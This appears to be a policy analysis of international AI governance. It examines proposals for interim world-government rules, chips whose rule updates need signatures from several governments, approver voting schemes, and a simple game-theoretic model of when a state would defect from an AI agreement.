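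In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, and that its rules should therefore be explicitly interim. The possibility of such power is a good reason to want an end date, but the date might not work because the project would face little outside pressure to change its rules.

Another Forethought proposal handles the timing better. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel found that an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI-driven progress, was about to begin. Governments would use the month to negotiate treaties. The panel should act while other countries can still make effective threats, such as to withhold essential equipment. The interim clause allows negotiations to end as late as five years after AGI, when those threats may no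 longer work.

The proposal also addresses the objection that any treaties from such a convention would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. One answer is that the United States might follow them anyway, and another is that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project. The first relies on goodwill, while the second gives other states a means of control besides a vote. Intelsat for AGI includes a version of the second in which, if the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted models and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

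A drafter can lessen the problem by starting to reduce the leader's votes before it is far ahead, and by putting computing capacity in other countries before the leader receives its extra votes. Neither step helps much if the leader can build a second project in secret.

### Chips that obey several governments

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes enforcing some rules through the chips that train and run AI. Each chip would have a second processor in a tamper-resistant casing. This processor would check computations against a set of rules, and might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

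The processor would accept new rules only if a set of governments, called approvers, had signed them with cryptographic keys. A government that wanted to abandon the agreement could not rewrite the rules on chips it already owned. It could make ordinary chips instead, but that would take time and give other countries a chance to react.

Under the basic design, every approver must sign, so each has a veto. This stops a coalition from writing a rule that slows only a rival's chips, but it also means that no new restriction can pass until the approver least worried about the risk agrees. The main alternative is k-of-n voting, in which k votes out of n are enough. With 100 votes and k set at 70, the leader in the step-down example would lose its veto over chip rules in year 4 as well. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, although a state unsure whether it will be the one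 outvoted might accept a supermajority.

The drafters could also program the chips to reduce the weight of the leader's signature on set dates. Aarne and Petrie think general rules about future rules are hard to write, because a computer cannot easily judge whether a new rule is fair. A table of dates and voting weights should be easier to write.

Each update would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and a chip without a newer one would lock down. This would keep users from running old rules. It would also create a hold-up problem, because any approver could refuse to sign and demand concessions as the expiry date approached. An approver that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign.

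Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current rules. With five approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can force a lockdown by refusing | Who can secretly extend old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | All five together | Any one |
| Three | Any three | Any three |
| Five | Any one | All five together |

A secret extension is dangerous when the approvers have just agreed on stricter rules, because one of them could sign an extension of the old rules for its own data centres and keep operating under them. Chips could report which version they were running and block a return to an earlier one, but a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Signing devices that number every signature might prevent two conflicting approvals, but Aarne and Petrie leave this idea for further research.

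Another solution is for the chips to fall back to stricter basic rules, instead of locking down, when an update expires. Small clusters could still run anything, and approved models could stay in use, but frontier research would stop. An approver's refusal to sign would do less damage. Major states would probably still reject a system that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie think the fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions.

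Much of the rest is also untested. Nobody has shown that the casing would withstand years of attack by a government. Nor has anyone shown that a chip can detect a dangerous computation, which is difficult because the danger often lies in how people use the result. Older chips without the controls would remain in use. A software flaw might unlock one state's chips while its rivals' stayed locked, and fear of this could be enough to keep major states out.

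### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask whether either would stay in such an agreement. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each state, and give both losing an AI race and a catastrophe a value of 0. The model has three other terms:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that a race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
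- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement, provided there is no catastrophe.

Breaking the agreement is worth U(W)(1 − P(doom))P(W|D) on average, so the agreement is stable if

U(W)(1 − P(doom))P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so the expected value of winning is 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. The agreement holds if the first state to defect has less than a 1/1.35, or about 74 percent, chance of winning.

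| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | The agreement holds if P(W\|D) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Even a state that is certain to beat its rival does worse by defecting if the risk of catastrophe is greater than 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. This threshold is one third when U(W) is 1.5 and one half when it is 2. Aarne and Petrie support their figure of 10 percent with a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But a government acts on its own estimate, which may be much lower.

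They also argue that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join. With the values in their main example it would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, which lowers the result to 0.96. The weaker state could also offer concessions that make the agreement more valuable to the leader.

A temporary voting privilege is one such concession, and the model shows how it might fail. Suppose the extra votes raise the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.2. The leader joins, since defecting is worth only 1.08. By the time the privilege ends, the agreement is worth 1 again, but the leader's chance of winning a race has risen to 90 percent. Defecting is now worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, so the leader leaves. It would stay only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 26 percent.

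The model probably makes agreements look too stable when the risk of catastrophe is low. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, it gives defeat by a rival state the same value as extinction, 0. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74 percent limit in their main example would fall to 68 percent. The model also treats every violation as a complete breakdown, but governments might tolerate a refused inspection and negotiate.

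Enforcing an agreement through chips can even make it less stable. If states only verify each other's conduct, the victim of a violation can start racing as soon as it finds out, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning near 50 percent. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has broken its own controls can race while its rival is still trying to unlock its chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, provided verification worked.

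### No privilege, or a permanent one

One argument for giving the leader no privilege is that other states have the most bargaining power before the leader pulls ahead, and they would be using it to get a promise to give up the privilege later, which they may be unable to enforce. If AGI arrives in the second year of a five-year term, a "temporary" veto covers the decisions that matter most. The leader would also keep its computing power and its companies whatever its share of the votes.

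The leading state can refuse to join, and an institution without the country that has most of the world's AI chips could control very little. Equal votes are therefore much less realistic in a body that can stop a training run than in one that only publishes findings.

One advantage of a permanent privilege is that the leader never faces a date when it must either break the agreement or lose its protection. The other members also know what they are accepting. If the veto can only block permission for dangerous activities, making it permanent may even make the system safer. A permanent veto over new restrictions is much harder to defend, especially once the leader has lost the lead that justified it.

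A leader's most reasonable fear is that the other members will write rules aimed at its chips or companies. This is the best argument for a permanent protection, but it supports one narrower than extra votes on everything. The treaty could permanently let any member block a rule that singles it out, with an independent panel to decide whether a rule does so. The leader would then have less reason to demand extra votes on other matters, and the members could let those votes decline from the first years of the treaty.
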